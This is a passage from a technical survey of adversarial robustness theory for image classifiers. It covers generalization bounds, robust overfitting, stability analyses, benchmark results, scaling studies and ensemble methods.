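A network with one hidden unit illustrates this. Suppose the unit outputs max(x, 0) and the last layer multiplies the result by +1 or −1. On a positive example the adversary wants a low final score, so it lowers x if the multiplier is +1 and raises x if it is −1. The hidden unit's input therefore depends on the last layer, and removing that layer changes the input.

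Yin and colleagues could still prove a lower bound for ℓ∞ adversaries. If the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch a vector) can be as large as P, the adversarial complexity of the scores is at least of order Pr√(n/m), whereas known upper bounds without an adversary depend on n only logarithmically. Researchers have derived upper bounds with an adversary in three ways.

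The first route replaces the worst-case loss with one that has no inner maximum. For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues used an upper bound on the worst-case loss that is computable by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization. Their complexity bound for this surrogate has no power of n if the first layer's weights have a bounded ℓ1 norm. At about the same time, Justin Khim and Po-Ling Loh used the loss of a second network, which they derived from the original by a tree-shaped decomposition.

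Such a result bounds the robust risk, but a small complexity term does not imply a small robust generalization gap. Suppose a network makes robust errors on 2% of its training examples, its surrogate training loss is 60%, and the complexity term for the surrogate is 3%. The robust risk is then at most 63%, which allows a gap of up to 61 percentage points.

A surrogate below the true loss is worse still, because a low value does not limit the robust risk. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, discuss a 2021 analysis that uses such a surrogate. It takes the loss at a perturbation found by a single gradient step, but the adversary may have a better perturbation. The analysis also assumes that the gradient is never smaller than some κ, and the bound becomes infinite as κ approaches zero.

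Awasthi and colleagues kept the true loss but studied only networks with one hidden layer. For a single unit that outputs max(w·x, 0), they found that positive examples with norm less than the perturbation radius r don't contribute to the ordinary part of the bound, because the adversary can move them to the origin, where the unit outputs zero whatever its weights.

The general bound for a network with n inputs and h hidden units contains the factor 1 + √(n(h + 1) ln 36). With n = 3,072 and h = 1,000, this factor is about 3,300. Even if every other factor were 1, it would take about 11 million examples to bring the bound below 1.

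They then tried to replace this factor with quantities that depend on the data. At its worst perturbation, each example switches some hidden units on and others off. One of these quantities is the number of different on-off patterns the sample can produce, which is at most h^O(1/r²) under certain assumptions. But m examples can produce at most m patterns, so this limit is informative only when it is below m. That is unlikely for r = 0.1, where the exponent is of order 100.

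Xiao and colleagues gave the first bound for the true adversarial loss of networks of any depth. They cover the class with a finite set of networks, so that every network in the class has a close neighbour in the set. Two networks with nearly equal weights may have quite different worst perturbations, so their worst losses are not obviously close. The proof handles this by comparing both networks at the same perturbed input.

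Let f be the network with the higher worst loss on some example, and let z be its worst perturbation. The other network, g, has a loss at z no higher than its own worst loss. The difference between the two worst losses is therefore at most the difference between the two networks' losses at z. With z fixed, the proof no longer has to account for the adversary and can change f into g one layer at a time.

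Suppose the network has l layers of at most h units, the layers have Frobenius norms of at most M₁, …, M_l (the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights), and inputs have length at most B. For an ℓp adversary with p ≤ 2, the complexity is at most of order

(B + r) · h√(l log l) · M₁M₂⋯M_l / √m.

For an ℓ∞ adversary, the bound has another factor of √n. A lower bound by Xiao and colleagues matches this upper bound except for the factor h√(l log l), so a bound of this kind must include the product of norms but may not need to depend on the width. Without an adversary, a known bound has only √l in place of that factor. For ten layers of 1,000 units, h√(l log l) is about 1,500 times larger than √l. The adversarial factor is large because the proof covers the weights themselves, and each layer has about h² of them.

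### Adding noise to the weights

PAC-Bayesian bounds compare two distributions over weights instead of covering the class. One is the prior, which is fixed before training, and the other is centred on the trained weights. The generalization gap is small if the two are close in Kullback–Leibler divergence. To get a bound for a single trained network, the proof adds random noise to the weights and requires that, with probability at least 1/2, every output changes by less than γ/4. A network that tolerates more noise has a distribution closer to the prior and so gets a better bound.

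*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the adversarial versions of these bounds. Farzan Farnia and colleagues (2018) proved bounds for particular attacks. Their bound for an attack that takes a single gradient step contains the factor 1 + C, where C is the product of r/κ, all the layers' spectral norms, and a sum of partial products of those norms. With ten layers of spectral norm 2 and r/κ = 0.1, C is about 210,000.

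In 2023 Xiao and other colleagues removed this factor and covered the worst perturbation. Let A₁, …, A_l be the weight matrices, ‖A‖₂ the spectral norm and ‖A‖_F the Frobenius norm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk is at most the share of training examples whose worst-case margin is γ or less, plus a term of order

√( [ (B + r)² l² h ln(lh) Φ + ln(lm/δ) ] / (γ²m) ),

where Φ = Πⱼ ‖Aⱼ‖₂² · Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ‖_F²/‖Aⱼ‖₂².

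Without an adversary, the bound has B in place of B + r and is otherwise the same. If r is a tenth of B, the adversary raises the main term by only 10% for a given network. The bound can therefore account for a much larger robust gap only if adversarial training produces networks with larger norms or smaller margins.

These proofs assume that the noise in different weights is independent. Jin and colleagues drop that assumption, so their bound includes the correlations between weights. They report that penalizing these correlations during adversarial training improves robustness.

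### A bound that ignores width

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds the difference between the adversarial and ordinary complexities of a class of networks by the largest average rise in loss that the adversary can cause for any network in the class. For standard activations and a loss of slope 1, this rise is at most r times the largest product of the layers' norms. The bound doesn't depend explicitly on width or depth, but depth determines the number of norms in the product.

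However, the bound does not shrink as m grows if r is fixed. Chu also considers a radius that shrinks like m^(−1/n), the rate at which a sample comes to resemble its distribution in high dimensions. For 50,000 images of 3,072 dimensions, m^(−1/n) is 0.996, so the shrinking radius makes no difference in practice.

### Real-valued functions without uniform convergence

All these bounds hold for every member of a class at once, which robust learning does not require. In 2023 Idan Attias and Steve Hanneke proved a real-valued counterpart of the theorem that finite VC dimension suffices for robust learning. Their condition uses the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, which is the largest number of points that can each be given a reference level so that, for every pattern of "above" and "below", some function in the class is at least γ above or below each level, as the pattern requires.

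If this dimension is finite at every scale, some learner succeeds for every perturbation map, in both the realizable and the agnostic setting. The learner can be proper if the class is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. Some nonconvex classes require an improper learner.

Linear functions with weights of length at most W form a convex class. On inputs of length at most B, their dimension is at most (WB/γ)², which does not depend on n. But B must also cover perturbed inputs, and this brings back the factor √n because the maximum length of a perturbation is proportional to √n. In the image example, with W = γ = 1, including perturbed inputs raises B from 10 to 12.8 and the bound on the dimension from 100 to 163.

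### What the experiments test

Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on random samples of 1,000 MNIST digits and a four-layer network on the whole dataset. In both cases, a stronger ℓ1 penalty reduced the robust generalization gap. This agrees with the theory, but a smaller gap does not guarantee a lower robust error, because a penalty can also raise the training error.

To test the effect of dimension, they resized the digits to 196 and 3,136 pixels while keeping the Euclidean norm of each image the same. The gap grew with the number of pixels. However, enlarging the images also strengthens the adversary. Each pixel of value a becomes four pixels of value a/2, and the adversary can change each one by r. For a classifier that gives the four copies equal weight, this is the original problem with radius 2r. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that the gap grows with r√n,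 but it cannot separate the effect of dimension from that of the radius.

Chu reports the opposite for dimension: in classification experiments on real data, the difference between adversarial and ordinary complexity did not increase sharply with depth, width or data dimension. Both findings can be right, since the earlier one concerns the error gap of trained classifiers and Chu's concerns the complexity of a class. Theory also predicts either result, depending on what stays fixed as the dimension n grows. For linear classifiers and an ℓ∞ adversary, the adversary's term grows like √n if the ℓ2 norm of the weight vector is fixed, but does not grow if its ℓ1 norm is fixed.

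For deep networks, Xiao and colleagues tested the role of the weights by training 88 VGG networks on small colour photographs. One of them, a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, had these errors at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Training | Inputs | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45% |
| Ordinary | attacked | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial | clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34% |
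| Adversarial | attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90% |

The product of the layers' norms, divided by the margin, was consistently larger after adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues use this to explain why the adversarially trained network has the larger gap even on clean images. They attribute the further increase in the gap under attack to the other factors in their bound, which are larger with an adversary.

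The second explanation is weaker. Most of the difference in those factors comes from the width h, which the adversarial proof introduces and the ordinary one avoids, so the difference may reflect the proof more than the networks. The bounds are also far above 100% for these networks, and upper bounds that large don't show which of the two gaps is bigger.

The evidence on norms is more direct, because weight decay, a penalty on large weights, changes them. Stronger weight decay reduced both the norms and the robust gap but raised the training error. At a setting of 0.009, the network failed to learn, and its training and test errors were both 90%. Even at the best setting, the smallest weight norm under adversarial training was about three times that of ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues suggest that networks with small weights cannot fit the perturbed training examples, so adversarial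 training leads to large weights that generalize poorly. They say that confirming this hypothesis would need much larger experiments.

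## Why can longer adversarial training make a network less robust?

Norm-based bounds depend on a network's final weights, regardless of how long it trained. In ordinary deep learning, test error tends to keep falling with longer training, so practitioners usually train for as long as they can. In adversarial training, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that after a certain point robust error keeps falling on the training data but rises on new data, which they called robust overfitting.

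### Robust overfitting in experiments

Their main experiment trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of 10 at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Other datasets showed the same pattern.

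| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Clean test error at the same two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2%, 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9%, 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3%, 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0%, 50.5% |

On the first three datasets, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose, so clean accuracy does not reveal the problem. The ImageNet figures come from continuing to train a network that another group had released.

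Robust overfitting also occurred in training with ℓ2 attacks, with TRADES and with one-step attacks. It differs from "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network learns to resist only the weak attack it trains on. A stronger attack on the training data reveals catastrophic overfitting, but robust overfitting appears only on new data.

Early stopping was the most effective remedy that needed no extra data. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept the weights with the lowest robust error on them. For a smaller residual network on CIFAR-10, these weights had a robust test error of 46.9%, close to the 46.7% of the best weights at any point in training. Training to the end gave an error of 53.0% with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, 55.2% with an ℓ2 penalty, 49.1% with mixup (training on blends of images), and 48.8% with cutout (masking part of each image). Smoother learning-rate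 schedules still led to robust overfitting, and their best results were worse. Wider networks were more robust, but they too got worse with further training.

Training with 500,000 extra unlabelled images and guessed labels did prevent severe overfitting, although the final error fluctuated widely around 47.1%. Stopping training at a good moment reduced the error to 40.2%.

Early stopping also changed how methods compared. TRADES had reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement on plain adversarial training. With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached 42.3% against the same attack.

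Later methods have reduced robust overfitting but not removed it. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls it a central failure mode of adversarial training that early stopping and weight averaging only partly mitigate.

### Stability and generalization

Algorithmic stability is a natural tool for studying training time because it concerns the training procedure rather than a whole class of networks. Suppose we use the same procedure to train two networks on samples of m examples that differ in a single example. The procedure is ε-uniformly stable if, for every such pair of samples and every test example, the two networks' expected losses differ by at most ε, where the expectation is over the randomness in training.

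The expected generalization gap of such a procedure is at most ε. We can show this by replacing one training example with a fresh example z and retraining. The original network was not trained on z, so its expected loss on z is the expected test loss. The new network was trained on z, so its expected loss on z is the expected training loss. By stability, these two expected losses differ by at most ε.

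Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a random training example at each step and subtracts α times the gradient of its loss from the weights, where α is the learning rate. We assume that the loss is convex in the weights, has slope at most L, and is β-smooth, meaning that the gradient changes by at most β times the distance the weights move. We run SGD on both samples from the same starting weights and with the same random choices.

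- With probability 1 − 1/m, a step uses an example that the samples share. In one dimension, convexity means that the gradient is at least as large at the right-hand weight as at the left-hand one, so the step never pushes the two apart. If α ≤ 1/β, smoothness stops them from crossing. The distance between the runs therefore does not grow, and the same holds in many dimensions.
- With probability 1/m, a step uses the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most αL, so the distance grows by at most 2αL.

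After T steps, the expected distance between the weights is at most 2αLT/m, and the expected losses differ by at most 2αL²T/m. Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer proved this bound in 2016. It grows with training time, but enough data can make it small.

### How the adversary breaks the argument

The first case in this proof fails when the loss is a maximum over perturbations. Suppose a model predicts θx, the correct output at x = 1 is 1, and the loss is the squared error. An adversary can move x by up to 0.1. If θ is slightly below 1, the prediction is too low, and the adversary lowers it further by moving x to 0.9. If θ is slightly above 1, the adversary moves x to 1.1. As θ passes 1, the gradient of the worst-case loss jumps from −0.18 to 0.22.

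Suppose the two runs have weights 0.999 and 1.001, and α = 0.1. If both take one step on this example without an adversary, the distance between the weights shrinks from 0.002 to 0.0016. With the adversary, the weights cross and end up 0.038 apart, 19 times the original distance.

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, point out that for linear regression with an ℓ2 adversary, such jumps occur only where the prediction is exactly right or all the weights are zero. With an ℓ∞ adversary, they also occur wherever any single weight is zero.

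Xing and colleagues treat the adversarial loss as a general non-smooth function. Earlier theory then bounds the distance between the two runs by a number of order

αL√T + αLT/m.

The first term does not shrink with more data. They also constructed a smooth loss for which adversarial training does drive the runs about α√T apart once T reaches m. Both terms stay small with m² steps and a learning rate of m^(−3/2), but 50,000 examples would then require 2.5 billion steps at a rate of about 0.00000009. They proposed instead adding random noise to the weights and inputs at each step, so that training rarely lands on a jump. They proved that this improves stability for some linear models and two-layer networks, and found that it reduced the generalization gap of deep networks on CIFAR-10.

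This bound does not depend on the perturbation radius r, so the term αL√T stays the same even as r approaches zero and adversarial training becomes ordinary training.

### A bound that depends on the radius

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, corrected this by bounding the jumps. The worst perturbations of an example under two different weight vectors both lie within r of the example, so they are at most 2r apart. If the gradient changes by at most L_x per unit of change in the input, switching between these perturbations changes it by at most 2L_x r. The adversarial loss is therefore smooth except for jumps in its gradient of at most 2L_x r.

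Each step on a shared example can then push the runs apart by at most 2αL_x r. Adding this to the earlier argument gives

expected gap ≤ 2αLT (L_x r + L/m).

The term with r grows with both the radius and the training time, and does not shrink as m increases. At r = 0 the bound becomes the ordinary one.

To bound the total excess loss, Xiao and colleagues add a standard bound on how far SGD's training loss is above the minimum. This bound is D²/(αT) + αL², where D is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. The table shows the sum for L = L_x = D = 1, α = 0.01, 50,000 examples and r = 8/255.

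| Steps | Bound without an adversary | Bound with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| 400 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 1,600 | 0.07 | 1.08 |
| 16,000 | 0.02 | 10.1 |

The ordinary bound is lowest after about 16,000 steps and the adversarial bound after about 400. With unlimited data, the ordinary bound could fall to 0.01, but the adversarial bound could not fall below 0.51. The constants are invented, but the adversarial bound first falls and then rises for any positive values.

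The analysis also suggests why two common techniques might help. Averaging the weights during training halves the bound on the gap. Training with a cyclic learning rate, which rises and then falls, usually takes fewer steps. For non-convex losses, Xiao and colleagues obtain a similar bound that grows in proportion to T even when the learning rate shrinks like 1/t at step t.

### Other stability bounds

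Uniform stability compares any two samples that differ in one example, however unlikely they are. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out that this makes the bounds independent of the data distribution, and develops an analysis that takes the distribution into account.

In *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, Tian and Mao (2025) attribute robust overfitting under PGD, the usual ℓ∞ attack, to its sign function. PGD uses only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, so if a coordinate changes from 0.001 to −0.001, an attack step of 2/255 in that coordinate reverses. Their bound depends on how much an attack magnifies such small differences. But they find the same weakness in a wide family of similar attacks, so replacing the sign function may not be enough.

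The radius term also appears when several computers train together. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, study K agents with N examples each. Every agent takes an adversarial training step on its own data, then averages its weights with those of its neighbours. For convex losses, their bound equals that of Xiao and colleagues with m = KN, so adding agents shrinks only the term without r. In simulations of logistic regression with ten agents, the robust gap grew with radius and training time. The gap was smaller when all agents were connected than when they were isolated. The bound does not predict this difference because it does not depend on how the agents are connected.

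### Do the bounds explain robust overfitting?

Xiao and colleagues tested their bound by training networks with a constant learning rate of 0.01 and radii from 2/255 to 10/255. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii. This agrees with their bound, whereas Xing and colleagues' bound does not depend on the radius.

The bound on the gap fits the timing in the original experiments much less well. It grows in proportion to the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In the CIFAR-10 schedule of Rice and colleagues, about 95% of this sum comes from the first 100 epochs. But robust test error rises only after the first learning-rate cut, when the bound is growing a tenth as fast as before.

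The bounds also don't distinguish robust error from clean error. They limit the distance between two sets of weights, which limits the difference in clean loss just as much. The same growing bound therefore applies to the clean loss of an adversarially trained network, even though clean test error fell slightly on three of the four datasets.

The radius term cannot be a lower bound on the gap either. A network with a million 32-bit weights can represent at most 2^32,000,000 functions. By the same counting argument as for ordinary error, about 4.4 billion examples are enough to bring robust training and test error within 5 percentage points of each other for all of these functions, however long training lasts. The improvement with 500,000 extra images also suggests that more data can reduce robust overfitting.

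More generally, a rising upper bound does not prove that the error rises. Zhang and colleagues adapted the bound for non-convex losses to classifiers with the usual cross-entropy loss, and their version keeps a growing term that does not shrink with m, even at radius zero. If this bound were a prediction of the error, ordinary training would overfit in the same way.

The lower bounds in this work concern the distance between weights in specially constructed problems. Networks with different weights can have the same loss, so these bounds do not show that the generalization gap is large. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025), which studies training when some participants are faulty or malicious, had to construct a special data distribution to make the generalization gap proportional to the instability.

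More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, do prove a lower bound on the robust gap itself. It applies to squared loss when the labels contain unpredictable noise of variance σ². If a network's output changes by at most K per unit of change in the input, and its clean training loss is R, then the robust gap is at least

σ² − (√R + Kr)².

With σ² = 0.25 and Kr = 0.05, lowering R from 0.16 to 0.01 raises this guaranteed gap from 0.05 to 0.23, so fitting noisy labels too closely must open a gap. But the gap can widen because the training loss falls, even if the test loss does not rise. The guarantee is strongest at r = 0, so it does not explain why the problem is worse in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

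### Learning rate and curvature

Xu and Zhang (2024) propose in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* that the curvature of the training loss explains the timing. For a loss of λθ²/2, whose curvature is λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate α multiplies θ by 1 − αλ, so θ diverges if λ is above 2/α. With momentum, which carries a fraction κ of each step over to the next, the limit is 2(1 + κ)/α. For the usual κ = 0.9, this is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. A high learning rate therefore keeps the weights out of sharply curved regions, and each cut to the rate lets them enter regions with higher curvature. Xu and Zhang also argue that a network can reach a low adversarial training loss only if the curvature is high in some directions.

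They estimated the 20 largest curvatures after each epoch for a residual network on CIFAR-10, with the same schedule as Rice and colleagues. The curvatures were small until the first cut. Between epochs 100 and 150, the largest grew fourfold, and the variance of the gradient between random batches doubled in those directions. Curvature kept rising after the second cut. In ordinary training, it also rose after the first cut but fell to almost zero after the second.

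Their PAC-Bayesian bound treats the weights as random because SGD keeps moving them about. One of its terms adds up, over all directions, the curvature λ times the variance of the weights. Once training has settled at a given learning rate, this product is

αγ / ( (1 − κ)(2 − αλ/(1 + κ)) ),

where γ is the variance of the gradient. By this formula, the first cut lowers the product at least tenfold, which matches the sudden drop in robust test error. The measured growth in λ and γ then raises it again by a factor of two to three as robust test error climbs.

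This account also fits the SVHN experiment of Rice and colleagues, where robust overfitting began before any cut in the learning rate. That run started at a rate of 0.01, so the limit on curvature was 380 from the beginning.

This explanation fits the last stage of training less well. The second cut sharply lowers the product again, yet robust test accuracy continues to fall. Another term in the bound rises when the variance of the weights falls, so the product alone does not determine the bound. The estimates also cover only 20 directions out of millions, and the formula assumes that the loss is nearly quadratic around the current weights.

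Changing the curvature directly gives a better test of cause and effect. Adversarial weight perturbation trains a network to withstand small worst-case changes to its weights as well as its inputs, which penalizes sharp curvature. In Xu and Zhang's experiments, this method limited the growth in curvature and reduced the robust generalization gap. But it also left the training loss high, so part of the benefit may come from fitting the training data less closely, as early stopping does.

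## How much of the theory reaches practical deep networks?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every submitted network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained networks in July 2026. The table shows the most robust network in each category, next to the accuracy of the best ordinary classifier on the same dataset.

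| Dataset | Attack | Robust network, no attack | Robust network, under attack | Best ordinary classifier, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

All four robust networks come from one 2024 paper, and the leaderboard had no newer entries. On CIFAR-10, the best network still misclassifies a quarter of the images when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range.

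Part of this error is the gap between robust error on the training data and on the test data, which depends heavily on the training set. The VGG-19 described earlier, trained only on real images, had a robust error of 0.02% on the training data and 58.92% on the test data. The best current networks train on far more images, most of them artificial.

### What more data and larger networks achieve

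Since the self-training experiments with unlabelled photographs, researchers have replaced the photographs with images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) list these results for wide residual networks in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*.

| Generated images | Depth and width of network | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | Accuracy under ℓ2 attack, 0.5 |
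|---|---|---|---|
| none | 34, 10 | 55.3% | 62.3% |
| 1 million | 28, 10 | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| 20 million | 28, 10 | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| 50 million | 70, 16 | 70.7% | 69.8% |

Training time also varies between the rows, so the table does not isolate the effect of the data.

The diffusion model learned only from CIFAR-10's training images, so its output adds no new information about the distribution. PAC bounds hold for independent examples, so they do not apply to the 50 million generated images. But the improvement shows that 50,000 labelled photographs are enough to exceed 55%.

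Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the effect of scale more systematically. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula for the loss. The formula has a term that shrinks as the network grows, a term that shrinks as the dataset grows, and a constant. The last two also depend on the quality of the generated images.

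The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the paper's largest run. That run used 300 million images and reached 74% robust accuracy.

In the runs on which the formula is based, the networks trained on almost every image only once, so the error during training was already an estimate of the error on new generated images. Overfitting to the generated images therefore cannot explain much of the error that remained.

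Results on scale differ for attacks outside any norm ball. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models with geometric masks, pasted objects, artistic renditions and similar changes. On average, the attacks' success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times more training data and 13.4 points lower with a model ten times larger. Larger models also tend to have more training data, so neither figure isolates the effect of data or model size. The most robust model was trained on far less data than some of the others, but that data was carefully selected.

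### Are the bounds vacuous?

An upper bound on error is vacuous if it exceeds 100%. Hanneke and Shaeiri's exact vote has an expected robust risk of at most 60d/(m + 1), where d is the VC dimension and m is the number of examples. The table sets d equal to the number of parameters, which favours the theory because the VC dimension of standard ReLU networks can be larger. It also treats CIFAR-10 as having two classes instead of ten.

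| Parameters | Examples | Bound on robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 50,000 | 720,000% |
| 316 million | 50,000 | 38,000,000% |
| 6 million | 300 million | 120% |
| 316 million | 300 million | 6,300% |

To guarantee a robust risk of 25% for the largest network, the bound requires about 76 billion independent examples.

Counting the possible networks gives a slightly better bound for the smallest one. With 6 million 32-bit parameters and 100 million examples, robust training and test error can differ by at most about 82 percentage points. This bound is nonvacuous but of little use, and it applies only to new images from the same generator.

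Norm-based bounds do much worse. Xiao and colleagues give a bound for networks of any depth, which can be applied to a network with ten layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50,000 examples with input vectors of length 1. If each layer merely preserves the length of every vector, its Frobenius norm is √1,000, and the product over the ten layers is 10^15. The bound on the complexity is then of order 2 × 10^16, and any value above 1 is useless.

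Bounds of these kinds are also vacuous for ordinary training of the same networks, which generalizes well.

### Does practice meet the assumptions?

**Exact RERM.** The theorems assume that the learner minimizes the number of robust errors. Adversarial training instead searches for the perturbation with the highest loss, which the network may classify correctly even when it misclassifies another. Suppose that at one perturbation the network gives the correct class a probability of 40% and two other classes 30% each. It classifies this perturbation correctly, with a loss of 0.92. At a second perturbation it gives the correct class 45% and a wrong class 55%, so it misclassifies the input, but the loss is only 0.80. A perfect search for the highest loss picks the first perturbation and misses the error.

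This cannot happen with only two classes. A chapter of Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024) argues that, for this reason, adversarial training should be a game in which the attacker and the network have different objectives.

The search for adversarial examples seems fairly good in practice. Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack is only about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack. Neither attack proves that a network is robust, so a stronger attack might still find more errors.

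Exact RERM may not be worthwhile for every image. Wang and colleagues studied training images that a network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack at a tenth of the usual radius. Weakening or removing the training perturbations for these images barely changed final robustness, and suitably weakened perturbations improved ordinary accuracy. Full-strength perturbations were essential for the remaining images.

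**A robust classifier in the class.** The VGG-19's near-zero training error suggests that its class contains a network that is robust on almost all the training images, although a stronger attack might find more errors. It is little evidence of robustness on new images. Bartoldson and colleagues also ran a small study with people and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. The robust risk R_U still counts those labels as correct, so a person who correctly names what an altered image shows can be marked wrong. The study casts doubt on whether the realizable setting applies at this radius, but it does not prove a 90% ceiling on robust accuracy, because a classifier could in principle keep the original labels for such images.

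**A known perturbation map.** Attackers may not use the norm that the defender trained for. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, Huang and colleagues report that adding 4 million generated images raised accuracy from 51.6% to 54.9% under the ℓ∞ attack used in training, but lowered it from 53.3% to 50.8% under an ℓ2 attack of radius 2. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tested ten RobustBench networks in several norms, also reports failures that do not show up when testing in only one norm.

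Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks to resist geometric masks drawn over the image. The networks also resisted masks of other shapes, but not masks of other colours. People correctly classified images with one such mask more than 93% of the time, even at its strongest setting. The theory covers any perturbation map, including one that contains all these masks, but a learner must know the map to carry out RERM.

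### Voting among networks

The theory's most direct practical advice is to train several networks and take a majority vote. If the networks failed independently on attacked images, a majority of five networks that each fail 30% of the time would fail on 16% of images, and a majority of 21 would fail on 2.6%. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves an exponential decrease of this kind.

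But that calculation treats the attacked image as fixed, and a real attacker can search for an image that fools the vote. Networks trained on similar data also share weaknesses. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) describes regions of the input space where all members of an ensemble do badly. The bagging theorem relies on exact RERM never erring on any perturbation of an example it trained on, rather than on independence.

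In *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out that stronger attacks have broken many ensemble defences, and they break another themselves. Their own boosting method is based on the condition that, for any weights on the perturbed training examples, some network does slightly better than guessing. This is much like the condition in the 2019 boosting learner, and it doesn't require any single network to resist all perturbations of an example. In their experiments, ensembles of adversarially trained networks built this way were more robust than single large networks.

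Other results suggest that how the members are trained matters more than the voting. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) also found that several small networks beat one larger network. It attributed the gain to adversarially training the whole ensemble as one model, not to combining networks that were already robust. Bagging instead trains each member separately. *LOTOS* (2024) improved ensembles of three adversarially trained networks by making their layers respond to different directions, but measured this only against attackers who had no access to the networks' internals. In *Learning from Peers* (2025), four members were more robust than three but needed considerably more computing resources.

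None of these experiments tests binomial bagging, in which each network trains on a random half of the data. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether such a method could reduce robust overfitting when adversarial training replaces exact RERM. No test seems to have appeared by early December 2026. A fair test would have to attack the networks' combined vote directly and compare it with a single network that stops training early and uses the same total computation.

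Computation is a further obstacle, because the guarantee requires on the order of d* training runs, where d* is the dual VC dimension. If the network class includes all linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 images, d* is at least about 3,000. Fewer runs may be enough for images, but the theory does not give a number.

The advice to penalize the ℓ1 norm of the weights has had less success. The penalty reduced the robust gap on handwritten digits, as Yin and colleagues predicted, but Rice and colleagues found it less effective than early stopping on CIFAR-10.

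### Explanations specific to networks

General theorems treat a network as a member of an arbitrary class. Another approach is to study how large a network must be to represent a robust classifier.

Suppose the first n coordinates of each input are 0 or 1, so they form a corner of an n-dimensional cube, and each corner has an arbitrary label. A last coordinate is 0.01 for positive inputs and −0.01 for negative ones. A linear classifier that uses only this last coordinate is always right. But an adversary who can change each coordinate by up to 0.03 can set the last one to zero, so a robust classifier must determine the label from the corner. By Sauer's lemma, a class that can do this for every labelling of the 2^n corners, even approximately, has a VC dimension of order 2^n. A network's VC dimension is only polynomial in its size, so such a network must be exponentially large in n.

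A robust classifier exists here because the perturbation sets of different corners never overlap. In 2022, Binghui Li and colleagues proved a result of this kind, in which high robust accuracy on the training data needs only a moderately large network, but high robust accuracy on new data can need an exponentially large one. They also showed that if the data lie near a low-dimensional surface, the required size is exponential only in the surface's dimension.

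Robustness on the training data takes fewer parameters than robustness on new data, because a network can memorize the training examples. One can take an accurate but fragile network and add a patch around each training example that gives the whole perturbation set the right label. Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li showed that this takes on the order of mn extra parameters for m examples in n dimensions. For CIFAR-10, mn is about 154 million. The patched network is accurate on clean images and robust on the training images, but as fragile as before on new ones. This explanation, based on representation complexity, matches the pattern in adversarially trained networks better than a bound that treats clean and robust error alike.

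It also fits the finding that larger networks are more robust, but size cannot be the whole explanation. In the table of generated images, the same architecture went from 63.4% to 67.3% with more images and longer training, so it could already represent a more robust classifier. The cube is also a worst case, since the labels of real images are far from random.

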